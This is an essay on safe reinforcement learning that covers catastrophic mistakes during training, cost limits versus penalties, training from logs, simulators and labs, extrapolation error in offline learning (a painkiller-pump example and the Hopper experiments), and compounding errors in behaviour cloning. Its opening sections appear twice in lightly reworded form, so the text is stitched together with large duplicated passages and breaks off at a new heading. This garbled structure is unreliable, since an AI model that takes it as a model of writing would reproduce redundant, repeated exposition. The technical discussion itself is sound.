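# Training agents on logged data, in simulation and in controlled labs to avoid catastrophic failures

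## Irreparable mistakes in training and the case for learning away from the world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer system learns how to act by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. Researchers have used this method to reach superhuman strength at Go and to control complicated robots. Errors are part of the method and usually use up only time and computing power. In some tasks, however, a single error can kill a person or destroy something irreplaceable, and good performance after training does not make up for that harm.

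One approach is to train the system where its errors do no lasting harm before deploying it in the world. It can learn in a simulator, in a closed laboratory, or from records of what people or other machines did. This protects people while the system is learning, but it is harder to know whether it also protects them after deployment.

### A robot arm and its vocabulary

OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated training tasks, with the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone working nearby.

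The arm can illustrate the basic terms, which *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines in the usual way. At each time step, the agent (the learning system) observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. For the arm, the state might be its joint angles and the positions of the parts on the bench, an action is a set of motor commands, and the reward could be one point per finished widget. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes the policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Unlike in supervised learning, where a system learns from expert examples, nobody shows the arm the correct motion.

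So the arm has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. One common method is to choose an action at random some of the time. Another is to be optimistic about every unexplored action, which steers the agent towards trying them. Neither method takes danger into account. The paper adds that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since an agent that coherently follows a bad plan over many steps may do more damage than one that acts at random.

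The designer can discourage the arm from hitting people by subtracting points from the reward for each blow. Alternatively, the designer can define a safety cost, a separate measure of harm that training must keep within a limit. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ d, where people choose the threshold d.

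OpenAI illustrates the difference between a fixed penalty and a cost limit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a cost limit, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate instead, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, gives two reasons for keeping reward and cost separate. First, nobody can work out before training which fine will produce which level of safety. Too small a fine yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a fine may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, even if a fixed fine leads to a careful final policy, it doesn't limit what happens before the policy becomes careful. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe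 reinforcement learning, still separates the two. It gives each task its own reward and builds the costs from constraints, such as a cost of one whenever the agent collides with a solid obstacle or breaks a speed limit.

A limit on expected cost suits harms that people can tolerate in small numbers, such as minor car collisions. It is a poor way to prevent deaths, because any threshold above zero allows some, and because the algorithm has to count collisions before it can adjust the penalty. Stricter versions forbid any cost at any step, but an agent can satisfy them from the first step only if it already has enough information to identify which actions are costly.

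### Why a penalty does not prevent the first catastrophe

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if the human overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The definition deliberately leaves the judgement to a person rather than a formula. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to an attack on infrastructure. Ray and colleagues point out that irreversibility alone would be too broad a test, because many good actions are also irreversible, such as a robot arm riveting two plates together. Below, a catastrophe means an outcome so bad or so irreversible that it must not happen even once,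 including during training.

Suppose the designers set the penalty for striking a worker at minus one million. The training algorithm receives only the rewards that the arm's motions produce, so this penalty has no effect on the policy until the arm hits somebody. A bigger penalty has a stronger effect, but still only after the event. Model-free agents adjust their behaviour directly from results and build no predictive model of their surroundings. Saunders and colleagues state that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Even then it may repeat the mistake, as in their Atari experiments, where agents that received penalties but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

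Even a small risk per step adds up over many steps. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic action at each step, the expected number of catastrophes over a million steps, a modest training run, is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. The chance of having none is 0.9999^1,000,000, or roughly e^(−100), which is effectively zero. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for an imperfect safeguard. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues measured 0.0001 deaths per frame after they had trained a classifier to block dangerous moves, and 0.005 with no oversight, which would mean 5,000 deaths in a million frames.

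A constant rate is a simplification, since the agent ideally improves as it trains. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the first catastrophe comes after 10,000 steps on average, and until then the agent has no catastrophe to learn from. To have a 95% chance of completing a million steps without a catastrophe, it would need a rate of about 1 in 20 million from the first step, when its policy is at its worst.

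Cleverer exploration does not remove the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a puzzle they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither has no evidence about which action is the good one. Trying either one risks permanent low reward, but an agent that avoids untried actions may miss the permanent high reward.

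Most learning theory escapes by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because somebody resets it after each attempt, or because every state is reachable from every other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption. They studied agents that come to act optimally, in the long run, in any environment a computer could describe. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment offers no route to near-perfect reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. Apply this to the event "the agent gets destroyed", and the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried. (An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal by this standard,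 because the best policy from inside the trap does no better.)

The theorem concerns unlimited time and agents that rule out no computable environment in advance. Engineers rule out a great deal, so I would not read the theorem as a forecast about factory robots.

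## Irreparable mistakes in training and the case for learning away from the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that scored well. Researchers have used it to reach superhuman strength at Go and to control complicated robots. Errors are part of the method and usually waste only time and computing power, but in some tasks a single error can kill a person or destroy something irreplaceable, and a good final result does not make up for that.

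One way to avoid irreparable mistakes is to train a system where its errors do no lasting harm and deploy it only afterwards. It can learn from records of what people or other machines did, in a simulator, or in a closed laboratory. This protects people during training, but it is harder to tell whether it also protects them after deployment.

### A robot arm and its vocabulary

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated training tasks, came with the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone nearby.

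*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines the basic terms in the usual way, and the arm can illustrate them. At each time step, the agent (the learning system) observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. For the arm, the state might be its joint angles and the positions of the parts on the bench, an action is a set of motor commands, and the reward could be one point per finished widget. The policy is the rule that links states to actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and in modern systems a neural network usually computes it. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Nobody shows the arm the correct motion, as they would in supervised learning, where a system learns from expert examples.

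So the arm has to explore. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. One common method picks a random action some of the time. Another assumes that unexplored actions will turn out well, which steers the agent towards them. Neither method accounts for danger. They add that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since a bad plan followed coherently over many steps may do more damage than random moves.

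The designer also needs a way to express that the arm must not hit people. The obvious way is to subtract points from the reward for each blow, but the designer can instead define a safety cost, a second number that counts harm and must stay within a limit. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, training looks for the policy with the highest J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ d, where people choose the threshold d.

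OpenAI explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a cost limit, the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper behind Safety Gym, gives two reasons for keeping reward and cost separate. First, nobody can work out before training which fine will produce which level of safety. Too small a fine yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a fine may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, even a fixed fine that leads to a careful final policy doesn't limit unsafe behaviour earlier in training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, still separates the two. It gives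 each task its own reward and builds the costs from constraints, such as a cost whenever the agent collides with a solid obstacle or breaks a speed limit.

A limit on expected cost suits harms that people can tolerate in small numbers, such as fender-benders. It works badly for deaths, because any threshold above zero allows some, and because the algorithm has to count collisions before it can adjust the penalty. Stricter versions forbid any cost at any step, but an agent can satisfy those from the first step only if it can already tell which actions are costly.

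### Why a penalty does not prevent the first catastrophe

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if the human overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The definition deliberately relies on a person's judgement rather than a formula. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors. Ray and colleagues point out that irreversibility alone would be too broad a test, because many good actions are also irreversible, such as a robot arm riveting two plates together. In what follows, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad or so irreversible that it must not happen even once, including during training.

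Suppose the designers set the penalty for striking a worker at minus one million. The training algorithm learns only from rewards it has received, so the penalty has no effect on the policy until the arm hits somebody. A bigger penalty changes the policy more after that first accident but can't prevent it. Saunders and colleagues state that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Such agents adjust their behaviour directly from results and build no predictive model of their surroundings. One penalty is not always enough either. In the Atari experiments Saunders and colleagues ran, agents that received penalties but that nobody blocked kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

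Even a small chance of catastrophe per step makes a catastrophe almost certain over enough steps. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic action at each step, the expected number of catastrophes over a million steps, a modest training run, is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. The chance of having none is 0.9999^1,000,000, or roughly e^(−100), which is effectively zero. The 1 in 10,000 rate is realistic for an imperfect safeguard. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues measured 0.0001 deaths per frame after they had trained a classifier to block dangerous moves, and 0.005 with no oversight, which would mean 5,000 deaths in a million frames.

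A constant rate is a simplification, since the agent will hopefully improve. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, however, the first catastrophe happens after 10,000 steps on average, and the agent has no penalty to learn from until then. For a 95% chance of a million steps without a catastrophe, the rate would have to be about 1 in 20 million from the first step, when the policy is at its worst.

Better exploration methods do not remove the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither has no evidence about which is which, so taking an untried action risks permanently low reward, while ignoring it risks missing permanently high reward.

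Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreparable mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because somebody resets it after each attempt or because every state is reachable from every other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption and studied agents that, in the long run, come to act optimally in any environment that a computer could describe. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment offers no way to get near-perfect reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem concerns unlimited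 time and agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, whereas engineers rule out many, so it doesn't predict what will happen to factory robots. It does show that guaranteeing an agent will eventually find the best behaviour, whatever environment it is in, means accepting that it may be destroyed or incapacitated.

One way to avoid irreparable mistakes is to use prior knowledge, which need not come from a disaster. Saunders and colleagues note that chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever touched. An agent that learned a good predictive model in safe surroundings might likewise avoid dangers it has never encountered. Another option is to let the agent ask a mentor for help, the remedy that both papers by Plaut and his co-authors develop. A third is to train the agent away from the world, in a simulator or lab where engineers can undo every error, which makes the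 theorists' convenient assumption true there. What the agent learns in training becomes its prior knowledge outside.

### Four places to learn

Amodei and colleagues set out many of the options in 2016, using an office-cleaning robot as their example. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Designers can program such a prohibition if only a few things can go wrong and they know all of them beforehand. They probably cannot list every failure for an agent that runs a power grid. One option for such an agent is simulated exploration, because the more it explores in a simulator, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. But Amodei and colleagues thought some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested that an agent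 might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world.

Applied to the robot arm, the choices look like this:

- **Logged data.** The training algorithm receives a fixed record of states, actions and results, say a year of movements by an older controller. The new policy moves no motor until training is over.
- **Simulation.** The policy acts, perhaps millions of times, but on a computer model of the arm and its surroundings. It can strike simulated workers and nobody gets hurt.
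- **A controlled lab.** The arm moves real metal behind a barrier, or the power cuts out whenever a person comes close. The worst result is some broken equipment. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a quadcopter, which can explore freely at a good height because a person or another policy has time to rescue it.
- **The world.** The arm learns on the production line, among the people who work there.

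Each of the first three methods has a limitation. A log contains real consequences, but only of actions that somebody took. A simulator returns a consequence for any action, but its accuracy depends on the program. A lab gives real results for whatever the arm tries, but the barrier that protects the workers also keeps them out of the training, so the arm gets no experience of how people move. The difficulty of including people in training is a general one. Saunders and colleagues considered accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many tasks, and they thought tasks with human interaction were the most safety-critical. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected the difficulty of simulating humans to move training out of simulators and into the real world. In 2026, however, developers of language-model agents have been moving some training the other way, into environments with no connection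 to outside systems.

### The argument in four premises

The case for learning away from the world rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full:

1. A catastrophe in training requires an action that reaches the world.
2. Learning from logs, in a simulator or in a controlled lab lets no such action through.
3. What the agent learns there about danger is true of the world.
4. The agent will act in the world as it did in training.

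Premises 1 and 2 together imply that no catastrophe happens during training. In a controlled lab, the arm breaks real widgets, so "the world" has to mean whatever lies outside the lab's bounds. Premise 2 is then only as reliable as the barrier.

That conclusion covers only the training period. Concluding that an agent that behaved safely by the end of its training is also safe to use requires premises 3 and 4 as well, and either can fail without the other. Premise 3 is false if, for example, every simulated worker stops at a yellow line on the floor but real workers lean over it. The arm may then have learned that swinging across the line is harmless. Premise 4 is false if the simulated workers behave just as real ones do, but the factory's lighting changes the camera image and the network produces a motion that it never produced in training. Amodei and colleagues treat both kinds of failure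 as distributional shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. In their example, a cleaning robot trained where there were no pets might try to wash one with soap. They worry particularly that machine learning systems often perform badly in unfamiliar conditions while their outputs still indicate high confidence, so that nothing prompts a human to check.

In both papers, Plaut and his co-authors grant that one could train an agent entirely in a controlled lab where it can recover from every error. But they argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel situations after deployment. They do not measure this, and the argument is stronger the more general the agent is. It applies well to a household robot, which meets surprises daily, but less to an arm bolted to the floor of one factory, which meets few.

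Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, a philosophical paper on giving AI systems absolute prohibitions, calls training in a safe, isolated "sandbox" the most straightforward solution to safe exploration, but lists three problems with it. The first challenges premise 3, because no simulation models every relevant feature of the world, so some policies that succeed in the sandbox will fail outside it. The other two concern agents that go on learning after deployment. Such agents still explore, and some of their exploratory actions could be catastrophic. Their developers also have less control over the data they learn from, as Microsoft found when its chatbot Tay picked up racist language from users. Both problems weaken premise 4. They also challenge premise 2, because if an agent keeps learning after deployment, part of its training takes place in the world.

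### How much a clean record proves

Engineers can partly establish premises 3 and 4 by cautiously trying out the finished agent, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can confirm. Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

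In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this formula whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it was valid for n above 30. Drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient in the trials had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods.

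If the arm runs 10,000 shifts without an injury, its injury rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 shifts. At that rate, a company running 100 such arms for three shifts a day each would injure somebody about every eleven days. The true rate may be far lower, since 3/n is only an upper bound, but lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million trials without an injury.

Running three million trials is practical in a simulator but seldom anywhere else. The bound carries over to the factory only if the simulated trials resemble factory shifts (premise 3). The trials must also be independent, so a thousand steps within one shift do not count as a thousand trials, and they must test a fixed policy. A stretch of training without failures is weak evidence about the final policy, because every update changed the policy being tested.

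### Whose failures are in the log?

The claim that agents can avoid catastrophe by learning away from the world also faces an objection, which applies most directly to logged data. Any catastrophes recorded in the data actually happened. For example, medical records from which an algorithm could learn that a dose is lethal include patients who died of it.

Strictly speaking, premise 2 still holds, because training on the record adds no new action, and leaving an existing record unused gains nothing. But if somebody runs an exploratory controller to collect data for later training, the risk belongs to the training project, even if the algorithm never controls a motor. A claim that the agent "learned safely" would leave out the dangerous part, which was collecting the data.

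A record without catastrophes avoids the moral difficulty but brings back the technical one. It may contain near misses, which give some warning and do little harm. If careful operators never let the arm swing past the line, though, the log has no evidence of what happens when it does, and the algorithm faces the Heaven or Hell problem for every motion the operators avoided.

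## What logged data can say about actions nobody took

Like the robot arm's log, which contains no swings past the yellow line, every record of past behaviour leaves out some actions. These omissions matter as soon as an algorithm tries to improve on the recorded behaviour.

Logged data usually consist of transitions, each containing a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the actions. For hospital records it is a mixture of many doctors and nurses, and for a factory log it may be an old controller plus the operators who sometimes overrode it.

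The support of a dataset is the set of state-action pairs it covers. In a small problem, a pair is in the support if it appears in the log. A robot arm hardly ever repeats a motor command exactly, so a pair counts as covered if the log contains enough similar examples, and engineers have to judge what counts as similar. They also have to accept large gaps. An arm with seven joints and ten options per joint has ten million possible commands in every state, so a log of a million steps could not cover even one state completely.

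Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline reinforcement learning as learning the best possible policy from a fixed set of transitions, without any interaction during training. "Off-policy" learning is a broader term for any method that can learn from actions a different policy chose. In most such methods, the agent keeps acting during training to collect more data, so it can still cause accidents. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, make this distinction for chemical reactors, where they consider it infeasible to run partly trained agents on a production plant.

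Imitation learning can also work from a fixed record, but it doesn't need the rewards. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a network learns to predict which action the behaviour policy took in each state. A perfect clone is exactly as good as the people or machines it copies. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better by combining the best parts of different records. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. From those two logs, it could conceivably learn to make an onion and carrot soup without more practice.

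The new policy can do better than the behaviour policy only if it acts differently in some situations. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions about courses of action missing from the data. Standard machine learning is poorly suited to this because it relies on a model facing the same kind of cases it was trained on.

### Where a value update leaves the log

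Many offline algorithms work by estimating values. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, a standard method, goes through the logged transitions and does four things with each:

1. It computes the current estimate Q(s, a) for the logged state and action.
2. It moves to the next state s′ and computes an estimate for every action available there.
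3. It takes the largest of those estimates, multiplies it by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, and adds the logged reward. The result, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the target.
4. It shifts Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target.

The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but not a′. In step 2 the algorithm evaluates every action in s′, including those that nobody took there. For these, the network extrapolates from other states and actions. If an extrapolated value is the highest, step 3 puts it into the target as though it were a measurement.

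Suppose a hospital's infusion pump can give patients a painkiller after surgery at a low, medium or high rate. Each patient then receives a score, which is higher for better pain relief and very low for serious harm. For simplicity, the choice of rate is the last decision, so a rate's value is the average score that follows it. The hospital used the low rate 100 times and the medium rate 25 times. It never used the high rate, which stops patients' breathing.

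| Rate | Times in the log | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 5 | about 5 |
| Medium | 25 | 7 | about 7 |
| High | 0 | 8 | −100 |

The estimate of 8 for the high rate is unsurprising, because the scores rise from 5 at the low rate to 7 at the medium rate, and a straight line through those points would give 9. But the drug kills above a threshold that no patient in the log crossed. Since 8 is the largest estimate, the trained policy chooses the high rate.

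The error then spreads to earlier decisions. Suppose a nurse first chooses between the pump and tablets, tablets have a well-documented value of 7.5, and γ is 0.99. If the policy used the medium rate, the pump would be worth 0.99 × 7 = 6.93, so tablets would be better. But the update uses the high rate's estimate and gets 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. The policy therefore chooses the pump and then the lethal high rate, a plan whose true value is −99. It gets the earlier decision wrong even though the hospital had tried both options there many times.

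Nobody was harmed while the policy learned this, so premise 2 of the argument for learning away from the world (no dangerous action gets through during training) held. But premise 3 failed, because what the agent learned about danger was not true of the world.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average is 10/√25 = 2 for the medium rate and 10/√100 = 1 for the low rate, so it is not certain that the medium rate is better. Ten thousand more infusions at these two rates would settle that question but add no information about the high rate.

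The pump example needs one unlucky guess, but taking the maximum in step 3 makes such guesses likely. Suppose the pump had ten other unlogged settings, each with a true value of 6, and the network's errors on them were independent and followed a standard normal distribution. Each estimate would be correct on average, but the largest of the ten errors would average about 1.5, so the highest estimate would average about 7.5. It would exceed the medium rate's 7 about four times in five, although all ten settings are worse than the medium rate. With a hundred settings, the largest error would average about 2.5. Real networks make similar errors on similar actions, which weakens the effect, but choosing the action with the highest estimate still tends to select one that the network overestimates.

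An agent that is still collecting data can correct an overestimate by trying the action, receiving a poor reward and lowering its estimate. With the pump, trying the action would kill a patient. Offline training avoids that danger because the agent doesn't act while it learns, but this also means it can't correct its estimate by trying the action.

### The Hopper experiments of 2018

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs that the data do not cover. They also measured how much it harmed the performance of DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions in which one network estimates values and a second learns to output the action with the highest estimate. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards.

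Fujimoto and colleagues trained new DDPG agents, without any interaction with the environment, on three sets of about a million steps each. The "final buffer" set came from the whole training run of an earlier DDPG agent, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make the data diverse. The "imitation" set came from a fully trained expert. In the "concurrent" set-up, two agents learned side by side from the same growing store of data, but only one chose the actions. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

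In all three set-ups, the offline agents did much worse than the agents that had collected the data. The concurrent result is the clearest evidence, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, and there was still a large gap in every trial. The acting agent could test its own overestimates. The offline agent overestimated different actions, which the acting agent had no reason to try, so nothing corrected those errors. The offline agent's value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable.

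The offline agent also failed to learn the task from expert data. It soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others with higher estimated values. Because the expert keeps doing the right thing, its log contains little evidence that the alternatives are bad. Plain behaviour cloning did best on this dataset.

DDPG could learn offline when the data covered enough situations and actions. Fujimoto and colleagues gave it only 5,000 steps from a policy that acted at random on each of two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. So DDPG learned better from random behaviour on a small problem than from expert behaviour on a larger one. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use offline learning for safety, because hospitals and factories have plenty of careful behaviour on record but cannot permit random behaviour.

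*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up by Fujimoto and other co-authors, tested existing algorithms on Atari games using data from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms again did worse than both the policy that produced the data and an ordinary agent that learned by playing.

These results are dated, in that they describe algorithms designed for agents that keep collecting data. Durkin and colleagues trace the growth of offline reinforcement learning as a field to 2019, when researchers clearly articulated the problem. Newer methods keep the policy close to the logged actions or use deliberately low estimates for other actions. Fujimoto and colleagues had already proposed one such method, which matched or beat the behaviour policy in all their tests.

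In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward movement from a dataset and trained agents to reach two goals. A method with no safeguard overestimated the value of the missing movements and reached neither goal after a million learning steps. A conservative version of the same method reached both goals using the same data, which shows that the data contained enough information. Jeen also found that the unsafeguarded method predicted higher values as the datasets became smaller or poorer, although the resulting policies scored badly. A high predicted value is therefore not evidence that an offline policy is good, and can be a sign that its data are limited or poor.

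### Two worlds with the same log

Jeen's conservative agent could reach its goals without moving left. It did not learn what would have happened if it had moved left, and no algorithm could have learned this from the logged data alone.

Suppose two worlds differ only in what happens when the pump runs at its high rate. The high rate is harmless in the first world, with a value of 8, and kills the patient in the second, with a value of −100. The hospital never uses it in either world. The probability of a log is the product of the probabilities of each choice the staff made and each outcome that followed. Outcomes of the high rate never enter this product, so every possible log has the same probability in both worlds.

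A learning algorithm's only inputs are the log, which is the same in both worlds, and perhaps some random numbers. It therefore selects the high rate with the same probability q in the harmless world and the lethal one. A larger network or a longer training run may change q, but by the same amount in both. An algorithm that always avoids the high rate is safe in both worlds but gives up one point per patient in the harmless one.

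Suppose that, before seeing the log, an engineer thinks the high rate is lethal with probability p. The log is equally likely whether or not the high rate is lethal, so p should be the same afterwards. On expected value alone, the high rate beats the medium rate only if 8(1 − p) − 100p > 7, which requires p to be below 1/108, or a little under 1%. The engineer would need evidence from outside the log that the risk is that low, or far lower if a death counts as a catastrophe.

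Fujimoto and colleagues analyzed Q-learning with a simple table of values instead of a neural network. Training never updates the entry for an unlogged action, so the missing number is whatever value the programmer put there at the start. They proved that the algorithm then finds the best policy for an altered environment, in which every unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value. If the programmer fills the table with zeros, the learned policy runs the pump at the medium rate, but filling it with tens, a common trick to encourage exploration, leads the policy to run the pump at the lethal rate. A neural network replaces the programmer's number with an extrapolation from nearby cases, which is often a better guess but depends on an assumption about which cases resemble each other.

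We can tell the two worlds apart only by adding an assumption, and some assumptions are much better than others. A rate halfway between low and medium is also missing from the log, but few pharmacologists would worry about it, because they have good reasons to expect its effect to lie between those of the low and medium rates. For the high rate, knowing how the drug affects breathing would settle the question. One could also assume the worst about anything unlogged, and many of the newer methods are based on this pessimism.

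It is tempting to read the gap itself as a warning, since doctors may have avoided the high rate for a reason. If so, they would have behaved differently in the harmless world, and the two worlds would no longer produce the same logs. But this too is an assumption, about the doctors. They may have avoided the rate because they knew it was lethal, or because the hospital's pumps could not deliver it. (Logged actions can mislead as well when something unrecorded influenced the choice, as in the example that Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives of holiday demand raising both the price and the sales of airline tickets.)

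A log can be very informative about the state-action pairs it contains. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, one logged example of each state-action pair that a policy uses is enough to evaluate the policy without error. Random outcomes require many more examples. It is harder to guarantee that the data contain what a good policy needs. Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would ensure a near-optimal result for an offline algorithm, so they assumed that the data covered the high-reward regions well enough.

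### Copying the expert and drifting away

Behaviour cloning seems to avoid this because it never computes a value for an unlogged action. If the expert never used the high rate, a good clone will hardly ever use it either. Durkin and colleagues expect cloning to work well when data are plentiful and the expert is competent, and they recommend it as a baseline for any offline problem.

Its weakness is that small errors can compound, because the clone's own actions determine which states it reaches next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed this effect. Suppose a cloned controller moves the robot arm a little too far to the left. The old controller never made that mistake, so the log contains no example of how to recover from it. The clone's next action is therefore less reliable than usual and may take the arm further off course, into even less familiar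 states.

If ε is the clone's error rate on the states the expert visited, and T is the number of steps in the task, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as T²ε. With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, T²ε = 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. The bound allows a mistake at every step, even though the clone agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's states. If the same error rate held in the states the clone visits, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε = 1.

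*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. If the clone never recovers from its first mistake, which comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), it loses all of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 368 steps, so 1,000 is an upper limit and not a forecast. The loss still grows steeply with the length of the task. A task of 100 steps loses about 5 steps, and one ten times as long loses about 75 times as many. A clone that sometimes recovers will lose fewer steps.

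An engineer who tests the clone on a held-out part of the log would not notice the problem, because the expert also produced those states and the clone would be 99.9% accurate on them.

The bound falls to Tε if an expert can label the states that the clone reaches. As Levine and colleagues explain, this means running the learned policy, recording the states it reaches, asking the expert for the right action in each, and training again on the enlarged dataset. Ross and Bagnell's remedies also need several rounds of interaction, in which control passes slowly from the expert to the learner. They tested these remedies on a racing game and on Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. On a factory floor, an imperfect policy would move a real arm during training, and premise 2 would no longer hold unless someone or something stopped the arm in time.

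In later research, compounding looks fairly mild when actions are discrete, like the three rates of the pump. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that changing the training objective alone may remove the harmful dependence on task length. Compounding is worse when actions are continuous, such as motor commands. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for broad classes of imitation algorithms, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when it is small on the expert's own states, and that longer demonstrations do not help. For example, if each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about 1.4 metres in 100 steps. These are worst cases, and many real machines damp small errors instead of amplifying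 them.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* describes two remedies. The first is to have the policy commit to short sequences of actions instead of choosing afresh at every step. The second is to disturb the expert during the demonstrations, so that the log includes states slightly off the usual path and the expert's recoveries from them. This extends the data's coverage where a cloned policy most needs it, but somebody has to make the deviations in the real system first. Doing so carries little risk with a robot arm behind a barrier, but on a hospital ward it would mean deliberately giving patients the wrong dose.

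## Staying close to the data, for reward and for safety

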